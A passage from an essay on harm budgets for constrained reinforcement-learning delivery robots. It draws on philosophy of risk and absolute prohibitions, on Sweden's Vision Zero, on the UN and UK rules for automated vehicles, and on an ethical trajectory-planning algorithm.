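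Their algorithm limits the average directly by keeping a running balance of harm against the budget. It adds no penalty while some of the accumulated budget remains. Suppose the robot in DOCK has a budget of 0.001 per trip and waits for 9,000 trips. The unused budget then lets it go Fast on the next 1,000 trips without a penalty. The average over all 10,000 trips is exactly 0.001, but people on the street during the last 1,000 face ten times that risk.

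A budget per trip also doesn't limit the total number of collisions, because it doesn't limit the number of trips. At one expected collision per million trips, a fleet that makes 100 million trips would have 100 expected collisions. If the collisions are independent, the actual number will probably be between 80 and 120, and the chance of none is about 4 in 10⁴⁴. A budget of 0.001, which lets the robot in DOCK go Slow on every trip, would permit 100,000 expected collisions over the same number of trips. If the company doubles its fleet, the expected number of collisions doubles too, even though every robot still meets its budget.

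The company could set a budget for the whole fleet instead, but an optimal policy would use it where each unit of risk earns the most reward. Suppose half the trips are in a district where a slow delivery earns 8 and half are in one where it earns 7, with the same risks as in DOCK. With an average budget of 0.0005 per trip, the best policy is to go Slow on every trip in the first district and wait on every trip in the second. Residents of the first district then get all the deliveries and bear all the risk.

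Limiting the fleet to one expected collision in 100 million trips would require a budget of a one-in-100-million chance of collision per trip. The fleet would still have a 63% chance of at least one collision. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating a risk that low at 95% confidence would take about 300 million test trips without a collision, three times as many trips as the fleet would make.

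## Absolute moral prohibitions under risk

A fleet of robots with a one-in-100-million risk of a collision per trip exceeds a harm budget of zero. It is harder to say whether the fleet also breaks a moral rule such as "never kill an innocent person". Philosophers call such a rule absolute if no amount of good can justify breaking it. Kant thought that people must always keep their promises, and Elizabeth Anscombe thought it always wrong to knowingly punish someone for a crime he didn't commit. These rules are clear enough when the agent knows what an act will do, but they give no guidance on an act that only might kill someone.

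### Any risk, only certainty, or a threshold

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers an act that, on the agent's evidence, has probability p of being of the forbidden kind. An absolutist can forbid the act whenever p is above 0, only when p is 1, or whenever p exceeds some threshold t between 0 and 1. If the rule doesn't forbid the act, good enough consequences may justify it.

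An absolute prohibition that forbids every positive risk of violating it is absurdly demanding, because almost nothing has a probability of zero on anyone's evidence. You may have made a promise years ago and forgotten it, so whatever you do now has some chance of breaking it. If an absolute duty to keep promises forbids any such chance, everything you could do is wrong, including doing nothing. A ban on any risk of killing would at least rule out driving a car.

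A rule that forbids only acts certain to kill someone is, by contrast, too permissive. Almost nothing is certain, so the rule almost never applies, and an agent could take a 99% chance of killing someone if the benefits were large enough.

Huemer applies the options to Anscombe's absolute ban on knowingly punishing the innocent. If courts had to be certain of guilt, they could never convict anyone. If they convict on weaker evidence, they will almost certainly punish some innocent people over the years, and whoever sets up the courts knows this. The ban therefore seems to rule out criminal courts altogether.

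The threshold view looks more sensible, but it requires someone to choose the threshold. It might forbid any act with more than a 10% chance of killing an innocent person and let the agent weigh smaller risks against the benefits. Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, asks why a 27% chance of breaking a promise should be perfectly acceptable if a 28% chance is strictly forbidden. Robert Nozick noticed a similar difficulty for natural rights in 1974. In that tradition, stealing even a pin violates someone's rights, so it is hard to see why any probability of harm should be too small to count.

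### The agglomeration argument

Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, argue against the threshold view with a case about two skiers. They are heading down separate slopes, and each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people unless you shoot them. Your moral theory requires you to kill people who are deliberately trying to murder others, if that is the only way to stop them, but absolutely forbids killing someone who is a threat by accident. You don't know whether either skier is doing this on purpose.

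Let the threshold be 10%, and let each skier have an independent 8% chance of being innocent. Shooting the first skier saves ten people at a risk below the threshold, so you ought to shoot. The same is true of the second. But if you shoot both, the chance of killing at least one innocent person is

1 − 0.92² = 0.1536,

which is well above the threshold. You ought to shoot each skier, and you must not shoot both.

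This violates agglomeration, the principle that if you ought to do A and you ought to do B, you ought to do both. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because for any risk above zero, enough acts will together exceed it. If the threshold is 10% and each act carries a 1% risk, it takes 11 acts.

The principle has exceptions. Huemer describes a bomb that Susan can defuse by cutting either the red wire or the blue wire, but that explodes if she cuts both. Cutting either wire is right only if she doesn't cut the other. The skier case is different because shooting one skier doesn't affect what happens when you shoot the other.

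An absolutist could still argue that risks accumulate, so that shooting the first skier uses up most of the risk you are allowed and makes the second shot wrong. Huemer replies by applying this rule to a long series of acts. Suppose courts convict only when the chance of innocence is below one in 10,000, a thousand times stricter than the 10% threshold. After 1,054 convictions at that level of risk, the chance of having punished at least one innocent person exceeds 10%, and the courts would have to stop convicting people.

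It is also unclear whose acts should count. If everyone's acts count, each conviction anywhere makes the next one harder to justify. If only your own count, the standard of proof varies from juror to juror. With a threshold of 5%, a new juror could convict a defendant who has a 5% chance of being innocent, while a juror who had already convicted somebody with a 4% chance of being innocent would need to be about 99% sure of the next defendant's guilt.

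### Risks to different people

Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied in 2008 that the threshold view can escape the argument if the prohibition rests on what each individual is entitled to object to. Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, groups them with philosophers who base moral rules on the demands that people can make on one another. Each skier can object to an 8% chance of being killed while innocent, but neither faces a 15% chance, so nobody has the complaint that would make shooting both wrong.

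This reply works well for the courts because a criminal justice system can keep the risk to any particular person low, even though it is almost certain to punish some innocent people each year.

Huemer has two objections. The smaller one is that several acts can put the same person at risk. If two acts each carry an independent 8% risk to one person, that person faces a combined risk of 15.36%, and agglomeration fails again. He grants that such cases are rarer.

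His main objection is a case in which a soldier fighting a just war can end it in any of three ways. Each would save many times more lives than would be lost.

| Tactic | Highest risk to any innocent person | Expected innocent deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Shoot the enemy leader's brother, who may be a non-combatant | 10.1% | 0.101 |
| Bomb a building whose 500 occupants may all be non-combatants | 10% | 50 |
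| Destroy one of ten cities, chosen at random, with a million non-combatants in each | 10% | 1,000,000 |

If the limit on each person's risk is 10%, the soldier may not shoot the brother but may destroy a city picked at random, because the random choice keeps everyone's risk within the limit.

A defender could add a limit on the total number of innocent deaths. That would rule out destroying a city, but it would also add together risks to different people, which the individual view was supposed to avoid. The objection shows that a limit for each person can't be the only limit, but not that the distribution of risk is irrelevant.

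The same is true of the robot fleet expected to cause 100 collisions over 100 million trips. Each person's risk is about 1 in 100,000 if the collisions are spread evenly over a city of 10 million people, but about 1 in 100 if they all fall on 10,000 people living near the depot. A limit of 1 in 10,000 on each person's risk would permit the first arrangement and forbid the second. But it would also permit a fleet ten times as large in a city ten times as large, with 1,000 expected collisions.

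### Deriving a threshold

Tarsney tries to show that a threshold needn't be arbitrary. He uses stochastic dominance, a way of comparing risky options that needs only a ranking of outcomes from worst to best. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach each level of value, and more likely to reach at least one. For a fair coin toss, a ticket that pays $2 on tails dominates one that pays $1 on heads, because it is just as likely to pay at least $1 and only it can pay $2.

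In his main example, you have tickets for a big game this afternoon but may have promised to help your friend Petunia paint her house. The game is worth 20 to you and painting is worth 5, if you made no promise. Tarsney represents the absolute duty by giving keeping a promise a value of plus infinity and breaking one a value of minus infinity. If the chance that you promised is exactly 50%, the options compare as follows:

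| Chance of an outcome worth at least | Painting | Game |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 50% |
| 20 | 50% | 50% |
| Plus infinity | 50% | 0 |

Painting dominates, so you ought to paint. If the chance that you promised is 49%, neither option dominates, because going to the game has a 51% chance of being worth at least 20 and painting has only a 49% chance. The threshold here is therefore 50%, and nobody has to choose it because it follows from the ranking of outcomes. If there is also a one-in-three chance that your team will lose and you will have a miserable time, the threshold falls to 40%.

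These numbers are far too high for a rule against killing. A 50% threshold would permit every action in DOCK and CROSSING. Tarsney admits that a judge shouldn't ignore a 49% chance of punishing an innocent person. He answers that avoiding dominated options may be only a minimum requirement, which leaves room for stricter rules. But a stricter rule would still need a justification for its own threshold. He also notes that uncertainty about everything else at stake can push the threshold as close to zero as you like. Then how much risk an agent may impose on a stranger depends partly on how unsure it is about other things.

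The result also relies on treating a kept promise as infinitely good, an assumption that is less natural for a prohibition. A robot that waits avoids hitting anyone, but that isn't obviously infinitely valuable. If waiting is always worth 0, driving isn't dominated even when it has a 99% chance of killing someone, because it still has a 1% chance of an outcome better than 0.

Tarsney proposes to deal with agglomeration by judging each choice separately. A combination of choices then has no risk limit of its own, so you may shoot both skiers. Even if you can hit both with a single bullet, he counts this as two choices, because you could have shot either one alone. But if you can only shoot both or neither, you face a single choice with a 15.36% risk, and the rule forbids it. You may therefore kill both skiers only if you also had the option of killing just one. Tarsney accepts that this is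 extremely counterintuitive.

He thinks that every absolutist has to accept something of the kind, and argues for this with a chain of cases. It starts with an agent who takes a 1% risk of killing an innocent person in order to save ten others. The next steps are:

1. A thousand agents each take such a risk, independently and with different people.
2. One agent takes all thousand risks over a lifetime.
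3. She takes them all at once, by pressing a thousand buttons.
4. She presses a master button that does the same thing.
5. The separate buttons disappear, so she can only take all the risks or none.
6. The risks become linked so that exactly ten innocent people will die.
7. She learns their names.

In the last step, she kills ten innocent people for certain to save 10,000, which an absolutist must forbid. The expected number of innocent deaths is ten from the first numbered step onward, and the chance of at least one death is about 99.996% until the risks become linked. An absolutist who permits the original 1% risk therefore has to object to some step in the sequence. Tarsney thinks the least bad option is to object to the step that removes the separate buttons.

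A limit on expected harm permits all of these steps if it is ten deaths or more, and none of them if it is lower. An absolutist who wants to accept the early steps and reject the later ones therefore needs a constraint that depends on how the agent's choices divide up the risk.

### Putting lives first

*Moral priorities under risk* (Lee-Stronach, 2017) defends moral theories in which some considerations always come before others. For example, preserving a life might come before preventing any number of mild headaches. Philosophers call this lexical priority. Algorithms that minimise harm first and use reward only to break ties have the same structure. Lee-Stronach answers three objections, which he calls the Permissiveness Problem, the Risk Problem and the Agglomeration Problem.

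The Permissiveness Problem arises if a death has a value of minus infinity, as harm does under the barrier function. *How to Model Lexical Priority* (Martin Smith, 2025; not the Smith of the skier case) illustrates this with a doctor choosing between three drugs for a disease that is fatal if untreated. The drugs have a 20%, a 1% and a one-in-100-million chance of killing the patient. All three have an expected value of minus infinity, so the theory permits the doctor to give any of them.

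Lee-Stronach's solution scores outcomes on two separate scales. The agent first compares expected deaths and considers headaches only to break ties. The doctor must then give the safest drug, and the method needs no infinite numbers.

Using two scales doesn't solve the Risk Problem, which is that tiny risks to life outweigh everything ranked lower. If driving to a pharmacy has a one-in-100-million chance of killing someone and staying at home has none, you are not allowed to fetch painkillers for a friend, or even for a million friends. Lee-Stronach therefore lets the agent ignore sufficiently improbable outcomes.

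Smith shows that the result then depends on how the agent describes the outcomes. Imagine 100 million identical pills, of which ten are poisonous and the rest cure headaches, and an agent that ignores any outcome with a probability below 2 in 100 million. If "a poisonous pill" is one outcome, its probability is 10 in 100 million, so it counts. If each poisonous pill is a separate outcome, each has a probability of 1 in 100 million and the agent ignores them all. If the harmless pills are also separate outcomes, the agent ignores every possible outcome.

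Lee-Stronach guards against the last result by ignoring an outcome only if it is improbable compared with the act's most likely outcome. As Smith points out, the agent can still change which risks count by dividing outcomes more finely. In CROSSING, the risk from waiting is 0.0002 per trip. If the wait lasts a minute, a designer could have the agent ignore this risk by dividing it into seconds, each with a risk of only about 3 in a million.

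Smith suggests ignoring outcomes that would be sufficiently abnormal, whatever their probability. A crash on a short drive in a well-maintained car might be abnormal enough to ignore. But drawing a poisonous pill from a pile seems no more abnormal than drawing any other pill, however large the pile. His approach might therefore permit the drive but forbid giving someone a pill from the pile, even if both had the same one-in-100-million chance of killing someone. Some people will find that plausible, but it would be hard to defend to the families of people killed on the road.

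The Agglomeration Problem doesn't arise if the agent minimises expected deaths, because there is no threshold to cross. But if not killing an innocent person ranks above saving lives, the agent in the skier case must leave both skiers alone if there is any chance that they are innocent. Twenty people then die because the agent avoids a risk that might be one in a million. Ignoring small risks would let the agent shoot, but it brings back a threshold that two risks can cross together even if neither crosses it alone.

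In a later paper, *Morality, Uncertainty*, Lee-Stronach proves that a theory with a fixed threshold can't meet a short list of reasonable conditions. For instance, its verdict on the same acts can change depending on whether they are described separately or together. It also fails when every option is too risky, because it rules out the safest option along with the most dangerous. A shield with a fixed threshold can do the same in CROSSING.

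The paper identifies two kinds of rule that do meet the conditions. One minimises expected wrongdoing first, as before. The other lets benefits add up towards a ceiling lower than the badness of the wrong. Suppose killing an innocent person counts as −100, and the relief of any number of headaches never adds up to more than 50. No number of headaches can then justify a certain killing, but enough of them can justify any risk of killing below 50%, a threshold set by the ratio of the two numbers.

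Lee-Stronach acknowledges the question of why, under the ceiling, relieving your headache should be worth less because a million other people have also had theirs relieved. He answers that the value of doing good can depend on not doing wrong. For example, happiness produced by torturing a child may have little or no moral value. This explains why benefits might count for less when the wrong is certain, but it is much less clear why a one-in-a-million chance of harm should affect the value of curing a headache.

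### Intentions and kinds of act

In the arguments so far, a risk of killing counts as a fraction of a killing, or at least as something to compare with a number. Tenenbaum rejects this for theories that judge acts instead of outcomes. If lying is wrong because it shows disrespect, a 10% chance of saying something false isn't obviously a tenth as disrespectful as a lie.

In Tenenbaum's example, a driver can deliver food to a famine area by taking a truck across farmland where children often play and are too short for the driver to see. Crossing is wrong even though the food is badly needed. During the harvest, a strictly enforced rule keeps the children away, and the driver ought to cross, although a child might still be there. He argues that these are different kinds of act, because the first seriously endangers children, while in the second the driver reasonably expects nobody to be hurt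 but can't guarantee it.

This fits how people talk about dangerous driving, and the boundary between the two kinds can be vague. Tenenbaum thinks that moving your aim by a millimetre, which makes hitting a bystander very slightly less likely, shouldn't turn a forbidden shot into a permitted one. He recognises that it is hard to say this without also permitting every shot, one millimetre at a time. Because his account allows a vague boundary, it doesn't settle the exact limit that an engineer has to enter into a program.

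Another approach is to forbid only intentional killing. The doctrine of double effect allows some harms that an agent foresees but doesn't intend, such as civilian deaths from an attack on a military target. If people know their own intentions for certain, they can follow an absolute ban on intentional killing with no risk of breaking it, even in a dangerous world.

Huemer objects that someone can intend to harm a person without knowing whether the person is innocent, as in the skier case. The rule also can't apply only to agents who want their victims to be innocent. A pilot who bombs a city to frighten the enemy into surrendering could then escape the rule by saying that he would have been just as happy if everyone there had been a soldier. The rule has to cover people whom the agent has good reason to believe innocent, which again raises the question of how good the reason must be.

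That objection applies to deliberate attacks. When a delivery robot hits someone, the collision is an unintended side effect of making the delivery. Someone can therefore believe that intentional killing is always wrong without believing that a delivery robot needs a harm budget of zero.

Huemer himself prefers to drop absolutism. If the certainty of killing someone is a reason of weight W against an act, a probability p of killing someone is a reason of weight pW. Two 8% risks then weigh 0.16W in total, whether the agent considers them separately or together. W can be enormous, but enough good could in principle outweigh even the certainty of killing someone. Tarsney thinks this gives up most of what made absolutist theories distinctive.

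### From moral views to constraints

A designer could write down a version of most of these positions for the delivery robot. In the table, each trip counts as one act, and Huemer's weight W is 9,000 units of reward per collision.

| Moral position | Constraint or objective | DOCK | CROSSING |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid any risk | Zero budget | Wait | None is feasible |
| Forbid only certain harm | Probability of harm below 1 at each step | Fast | Fast |
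| Forbid any act with a risk above 0.001 | Limit on the risk at each step | Slow | Slow |
| Forbid a total risk above 10% | Limit on the risk over the robot's lifetime | Slow on 105 trips, then Wait | None is feasible beyond 526 trips |
| Put safety first | Minimise harm, then maximise reward | Wait | Wait |
| Give harm a finite weight | Fixed penalty of 9,000 | Wait | Slow |

Under the lifetime limit, the robot is in the same position as Huemer's experienced juror. After 105 slow trips in DOCK, it has to stay in the loading bay, while a new robot with the same brakes and sensors can take over its route. In CROSSING, waiting is enough by itself to use up the limit after 526 trips.

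A per-act threshold requires the designer to decide what counts as one act. Suppose a slow trip lasts 1,000 seconds and its risk of 0.001 is spread evenly. If the robot makes one decision at the start, a limit of 0.0001 per act forbids the trip. If it makes a new decision every second, each decision carries a risk of about 0.000001, and the same limit permits the trip. Philosophers can argue about how to count acts, but the designer of a CMDP often chooses the length of a time step for convenience.

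Randomising causes a similar problem. Suppose the robot in DOCK tosses a coin to decide whether to go Slow. A per-act limit of 0.0005 permits this policy if the act includes the coin toss, but forbids it if the act begins when the robot sets off. The soldier who picks a city at random relies on the same ambiguity.

The individual view needs a separate cost and budget for each person. This is possible in principle because a CMDP can have more than one constraint, but a fleet would need a constraint for every resident and a way to identify who was on the pavement. The single cost used in most benchmarks doesn't distinguish a hundred collisions with a hundred different people from a hundred collisions with one person who lives near the depot.

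A cost function usually leaves out consent too. A collision with a test engineer who agreed to stand in front of the robot has the same cost as one with a child who didn't. The designer could fix this by recording consent in the state and giving the two collisions different costs.

Intention is harder to add. A robot that nudges a pedestrian aside to clear its path can incur the same cost as one that slips on ice into the same pedestrian. The difference is why each robot moved, which a cost that depends only on states and actions doesn't record. The designer could penalise steering towards people, but that would also penalise a robot that steers towards one person to avoid hitting another.

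Finally, the designer has to decide whether the cost includes deaths that the agent fails to prevent. If it includes only innocent people whom the agent kills, leaving both skiers alone has a cost of zero, so a zero budget is feasible. If it includes every death, leaving them alone has a cost of 20 and shooting them has a cost of 2, so no policy meets a zero budget.

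## Is a positive budget a moral concession or a technical necessity?

Suppose a company gives the robot in CROSSING a harm budget of 0.001, which lets it go Slow on every trip. An engineer might defend this by saying that zero harm is impossible there, since even waiting carries a risk of 0.0002. A cyclist might say that the company has decided to accept some collisions so that it can sell deliveries. The engineer is right about 0.0002 of the budget, and the cyclist is right about the remaining 0.0008.

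### The case for zero

Wagner and colleagues argue that using a positive threshold confuses the problem statement with an algorithm setting. The problem statement should specify zero collisions, while a limit of 15 or 25 often reflects only what an algorithm needs to learn.

Suppose training stalls at a limit of zero, and the designer raises the limit to 15 to get the robot moving. She has learned something about her algorithm, but not how many collisions pedestrians ought to tolerate. If she would return the limit to zero as soon as a better algorithm was available, she was using 15 only as a tuning parameter.

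Wagner and colleagues add that a limit of zero gives researchers a clear target. Under a limit of 25, an algorithm that cuts the cost per episode from 20 to 2 counts as "safe" both before and after the improvement. They apply the zero limit only to the finished policy, and assume that training happens in a simulator or another setting where violations do no damage.

But a requirement that no policy can meet gives the robot no basis for choosing what to do. Wait, Slow and Fast all exceed a zero budget in CROSSING, so the constraint doesn't distinguish between them, even though Fast is 50 times as risky as Wait.

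The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* discusses a similar medical problem from the philosopher Frank Jackson. Jill is treating a patient for a minor skin complaint. Drug A will help without curing him. One of drugs B and C will cure him completely and the other will kill him, but Jill can't tell which is which. "Prescribe the best drug" is useless advice to her. She ought to prescribe A, even though she knows it isn't the best of the three. Morality should give people guidance they can use, so the rule in CROSSING should be "make a collision as unlikely as you can" rather than "never hit anyone", which isn't usable guidance there.

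In theory, Wagner and colleagues' SB-TRPO still converges to the least harmful behaviour when a zero budget is infeasible, so the robot in CROSSING would wait. But putting even the smallest reduction in harm ahead of any reward, however large, needs its own justification.

### What "ought implies can" excuses

Many philosophers accept that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. No policy in CROSSING has an expected harm below 0.0002, so a designer can't have a duty to find one. Jansen and colleagues point out that safety becomes a quantity once chance is involved, because even when every action in a state is dangerous, one may be safer than the rest. Yang and colleagues, who designed the probabilistic logic shields, also call safety "a matter of degree".

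This argument supports a budget of d_min but not a higher one. A lifeguard who can reach only four of five swimmers in trouble still has to rescue those four. Similarly, the company's inability to get below 0.0002 doesn't explain why it chose 0.001.

Treating safety as a matter of degree doesn't settle how much safety to require, either. The shield that Yang and colleagues propose multiplies the probability of each action by the probability that the action is safe, then rescales the results to add up to one. If the robot in CROSSING initially chooses each action a third of the time, the shield makes it only slightly safer, changing the probabilities to about 33.5% for Wait, 33.4% for Slow and 33.1% for Fast.

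Yang and colleagues therefore also penalise unsafe policies during training, with a weight α. When risks are small, the penalty is roughly α times the risk, so α fixes how much extra reward offsets a given increase in risk. The robot in CROSSING would wait only if α were above 10,000, and someone has to decide whether to set it that high.

The excuse also depends on the state from which we measure d_min. If the company sent the robot into traffic from a loading bay where it could have waited safely, d_min from the loading bay was zero. The software that takes over at the crossing can't avoid the 0.0002, but the company could have avoided it by keeping the robot in the bay.

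### Who bears the risk

Over a million trips in CROSSING, a robot that always goes Slow causes an expected 1,000 collisions, 800 more than a robot that always waits. In return, the company and its customers gain 8 million units of reward. Some of the people in those 800 collisions will never have ordered a parcel, so they bear the risk without sharing the gain. Their position differs from that of someone who cycles to the shop to save half an hour, who may accept a slightly higher risk of an accident for her own benefit.

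This makes the budget look like a concession at other people's expense, but ordinary driving involves the same kind of concession. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it is permissible to drive a friend to the airport even though you might kill a pedestrian on the way. A government that permits a slightly polluting new technology also exposes people who never agreed to the risk, and if enough people are exposed, some will almost certainly suffer serious harm. Allowing some risks to others does not require allowing all of them. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposes that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Road traffic arguably meets this condition, at least roughly, because most people who walk beside roads also depend on the goods and services that travel along them. A fleet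 of robots that drives through one neighbourhood to serve another would be harder to justify this way, unless the first neighbourhood got something in return.

Contractualists test moral rules by asking whether anyone could reasonably reject them, but they disagree about whether to ask before or after the harm occurs. Suppose the million trips serve a million residents, one each, and spread the risk evenly. "Ex ante" contractualists ask before anyone knows who will get hurt, when each resident faces an extra risk of 0.0008 in return for a delivery worth 8 units. If most collisions are minor, everyone might reasonably accept, so these contractualists can accept a positive budget if it is a good bet for each person exposed. "Ex post" contractualists ask after 800 people have been hit, each with a stronger complaint than any customer whose parcel would have been late, and would find the same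 budget much harder to justify.

Refusing a risk can also hurt people. Suppose a van makes the delivery when the robot in DOCK stays in its loading bay, and the van's collision risk is 0.003 per trip. A zero budget for the robot then leads to 3,000 expected collisions per million deliveries, compared with 1,000 if the robot goes Slow. The van's collisions don't count towards the robot's J_c. If the designer includes them, going Slow is the least harmful of the robot's three options, and she can justify it without any concession to usefulness.

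Real evidence of this kind exists for self-driving cars. The UK government's consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026) cites research in which the robotaxi company Waymo reported 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 56.7 million driverless miles. The government warns that the result comes from one operator in the United States and may not apply to others.

The argument holds only to the extent that the new vehicles replace more dangerous ones. If robot deliveries are so cheap that customers order four times as many, the robots will cause 4,000 collisions where the vans would have caused 3,000.

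### Three reasons for a budget above zero

A designer may set d above zero because no policy can avoid some harm, because her algorithm needs slack, or because she accepts more harm to make the robot useful. With a budget of 0.001, the robot goes Slow on every trip in both versions of the example, but the unavoidable part of the budget differs:

| Version | Unavoidable collisions per million trips | Further collisions | Reward gained from driving |
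|---|---|---|---|
| DOCK | 0 | 1,000 | 8 million |
| CROSSING | 200 | 800 | 8 million |

If we take the robot's position in traffic as given, the first 0.0002 of the budget in CROSSING is a technical necessity and the rest, up to 0.001, is a moral concession. In DOCK, the whole budget is a moral concession unless the robot is replacing something more dangerous.

The Lagrange multiplier λ measures how much reward the concession adds per extra collision allowed. In CROSSING, the optimal λ is 10,000, so each extra collision adds 10,000 units of reward. If the company raised the budget to 0.004, the robot would sometimes go Fast, and each further collision would add only about 222 units. If a company published λ as well as d, people could see how much reward it gained from the last collision it allowed.

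Slack is different because nobody accepts the harm in exchange for more deliveries. Suppose a designer wants the robot in CROSSING to be as safe as possible, but sets the budget at 0.00021 to give dual ascent a margin. The robot can then cause ten more collisions per million trips than it would by waiting. The company could explain this to the people involved only by saying that its convergence proof required Slater's condition.

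This is a reason to change the algorithm. In a small problem, a two-stage method that minimises harm first finds the safest policy without any slack. A designer who prefers to keep dual ascent can allow slack in a simulator, where collisions hurt nobody. Before deploying the robot, she can then remove every action that isn't among the safest, which leaves only Wait in CROSSING.

An engineer could object that no such method works on a realistic problem. Even policies trained with SB-TRPO often broke the constraint on Point Goal. If no method can do better, the remaining harm may seem as unavoidable as the 0.0002 in CROSSING.

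But the company can still add a shield, fence off the route or leave the robot switched off. If it deploys the robot anyway, it has accepted the remaining harm because the robot is useful, and it should defend the decision on those grounds. A weak algorithm increases the harm the company accepts by deploying the robot, but it doesn't make a positive budget technically necessary.

### Sweden's Vision Zero

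Road safety authorities have faced the same question for decades. Sweden's parliament adopted a policy called Vision Zero in 1997, according to a government statement to the United Nations published by Sweden Abroad. Under it, the only acceptable number of traffic deaths and serious injuries is zero. Sweden now has around 2 road deaths per 100,000 people a year, one of the lowest rates in the world, but with a population of about 10 million, that is still around 200 deaths a year.

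Sweden is pursuing zero road deaths and serious injuries through interim targets, without banning driving. Under the current targets, described in the Swedish Transport Administration's (Trafikverket's) *Analysis of road safety trends 2022*, annual deaths should fall from an average of 266 in 2017–2019 to at most 133 in 2030, and serious injuries should fall by 25%. The government agency Trafikanalys (2025) found that both had fallen since 2009, but too slowly to meet the 2030 targets. SAFER (2026), a Swedish traffic-safety research centre, repeated the warning in May 2026, when Sweden published a new action plan with more than 300 measures.

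The figure of 133 resembles a harm budget, but the Swedish authorities would much prefer 50 deaths to 133. An agent maximising reward under a budget of 133 deaths would raise speed limits until expected deaths reached 133.

Vision Zero also puts much of the responsibility on the people who design roads and vehicles. Drivers will make mistakes, so the system should keep those mistakes from killing anyone. In a CMDP, this amounts to lowering d_min. Vision Zero therefore supports Wagner and colleagues on what the goal should be, but it doesn't support imposing zero as a constraint on every journey today, which Sweden has never tried.

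### "Unreasonable risk" in the UN rules

International rules for driverless cars allow some risk. The United Nations forum that sets vehicle standards adopted its first regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must present a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, showing that their systems pose no unreasonable safety risk. Manufacturers must also run audited safety management systems and keep monitoring their vehicles on the road (UN News, 2026).

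According to the UK consultation paper, the regulation also requires a level of safety at least equal to that of a competent and careful human driver. This roughly defines "unreasonable" but sets no numerical limit. A careful driver has a positive risk of killing someone, so the standard permits a positive risk too. It doesn't require that risk to be the lowest achievable.

The drafters also considered vehicles that are too cautious. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulations, lists guidance on a draft paragraph about unreasonable disruption to traffic. A car that stopped in the road whenever it couldn't rule out a collision might not comply with that paragraph, even if it rarely hit anyone.

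The rules haven't taken effect yet. The UK government expected them to come into force in early 2027 if the forum adopted them. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, Stefano Ammirati of the FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomed them as the start of a regulatory framework but cautioned against treating them as final proof that the technology is safe.

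### The UK's careful and competent driver

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the British government to write a statement of safety principles with two aims. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and their use should make roads in Great Britain safer than they would otherwise be.

Meeting the first aim doesn't guarantee the second. If driverless cars halve the risk per mile but people travel three times as far, deaths will rise by half. The section of the Act that sets out these aims doesn't specify whether "road safety" refers to the risk per mile or the total number of deaths.

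*Automated vehicles*, the consultation paper accompanying the government's June 2026 draft statement, says it would be unrealistic to expect zero collisions. It proposes a safety standard equivalent to that of careful and competent drivers, the minimum the Act allows. The government argues that a higher standard would go beyond the international rules and delay driverless cars, which it expects to save lives. This is the argument from inaction again, and it depends on the cars being as safe as the government hopes.

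In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents supported the standard and 39% opposed it. Some wanted a more ambitious standard, while others doubted that driverless cars could meet even this one, or that it would reduce collisions.

The draft sets no numerical limit such as "x% fewer collisions than human drivers". The government says the first British deployments will be too small to show whether a vehicle meets such a limit, and collision statistics will arrive too late to help decide whether to authorise the vehicle. Inspectors would instead look for careful behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to bad weather. The government assumes that vehicles that behave like careful drivers will be as safe as them, and plans to check this each year once the vehicles are on the road.

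Under one draft principle, vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". An ordinary harm budget limits total harm but not its distribution, so it would allow a fleet to protect its passengers by endangering cyclists.

None of this applies to any cars yet. The consultation was due to close on 9 September 2026, and the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026) reports that the final statement should go before Parliament next year. Both Houses must approve it before the government can authorise any vehicle under the Act.

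### Maximum acceptable risk

Engineers have to turn the laws' terms "unreasonable" and "careful" into software. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) describe one way to do this in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*. They accept that driving always involves some risk of a collision, and that a car that had to avoid all risk would not move.

The planner generates many paths for the next few seconds. For each path and each road user, it multiplies the probability of a collision by the expected injury on a scale from 0 to 1, and takes the highest value along the path. A path is acceptable only if these risks stay below a limit called the maximum acceptable risk. For example, the car stays behind a cyclist if overtaking would exceed the limit. Among the acceptable paths, the planner chooses the one with the best combination of low risk, progress and comfort,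 then plans again at the next time step.

If no path is acceptable, the planner ignores progress and comfort and chooses by risk alone until an acceptable path appears. This rule lets it choose an action in CROSSING, where no action meets a zero budget. Suppose every collision there has an injury score of 1 and the limit is 0.0001. All three actions exceed the limit, so the planner picks the least risky one, which is to wait. It would do the same with a limit of zero.

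The planner is also less likely than a CMDP to use its whole allowance, because risk still counts against a path below the limit. With a limit of 0.001 in CROSSING, Slow becomes acceptable, but whether the robot goes depends on how heavily the designer weighs risk against progress.

When no path is acceptable, the planner minimises a risk score that includes total harm but also penalises unequal risks and the worst possible injury, and gives less weight to people who are responsible for the danger. Suppose one path gives the passenger a risk of 1% and a cyclist 3%, and another gives each 2.5%. If the worst possible injury is the same on both paths and we leave responsibility aside, equal weights on average risk and inequality favour the second path, although its total risk is 5% instead of 4%. A designer who thinks necessity excuses only the least achievable harm would have to justify the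 extra percentage point on grounds of fairness.

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios. Compared with a planner that protected only its own car, it greatly reduced the highest risks to pedestrians and cyclists, with little change in the risk to the car. In the accidents that occurred, the harm to other road users was similar under both planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to inaccurate risk estimates and a small number of accidents. The simulated road users also didn't react to the car. Researchers are still working on whose risk such planners should consider, and *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) proposes a planner that can switch between the perspectives of all the road users involved.

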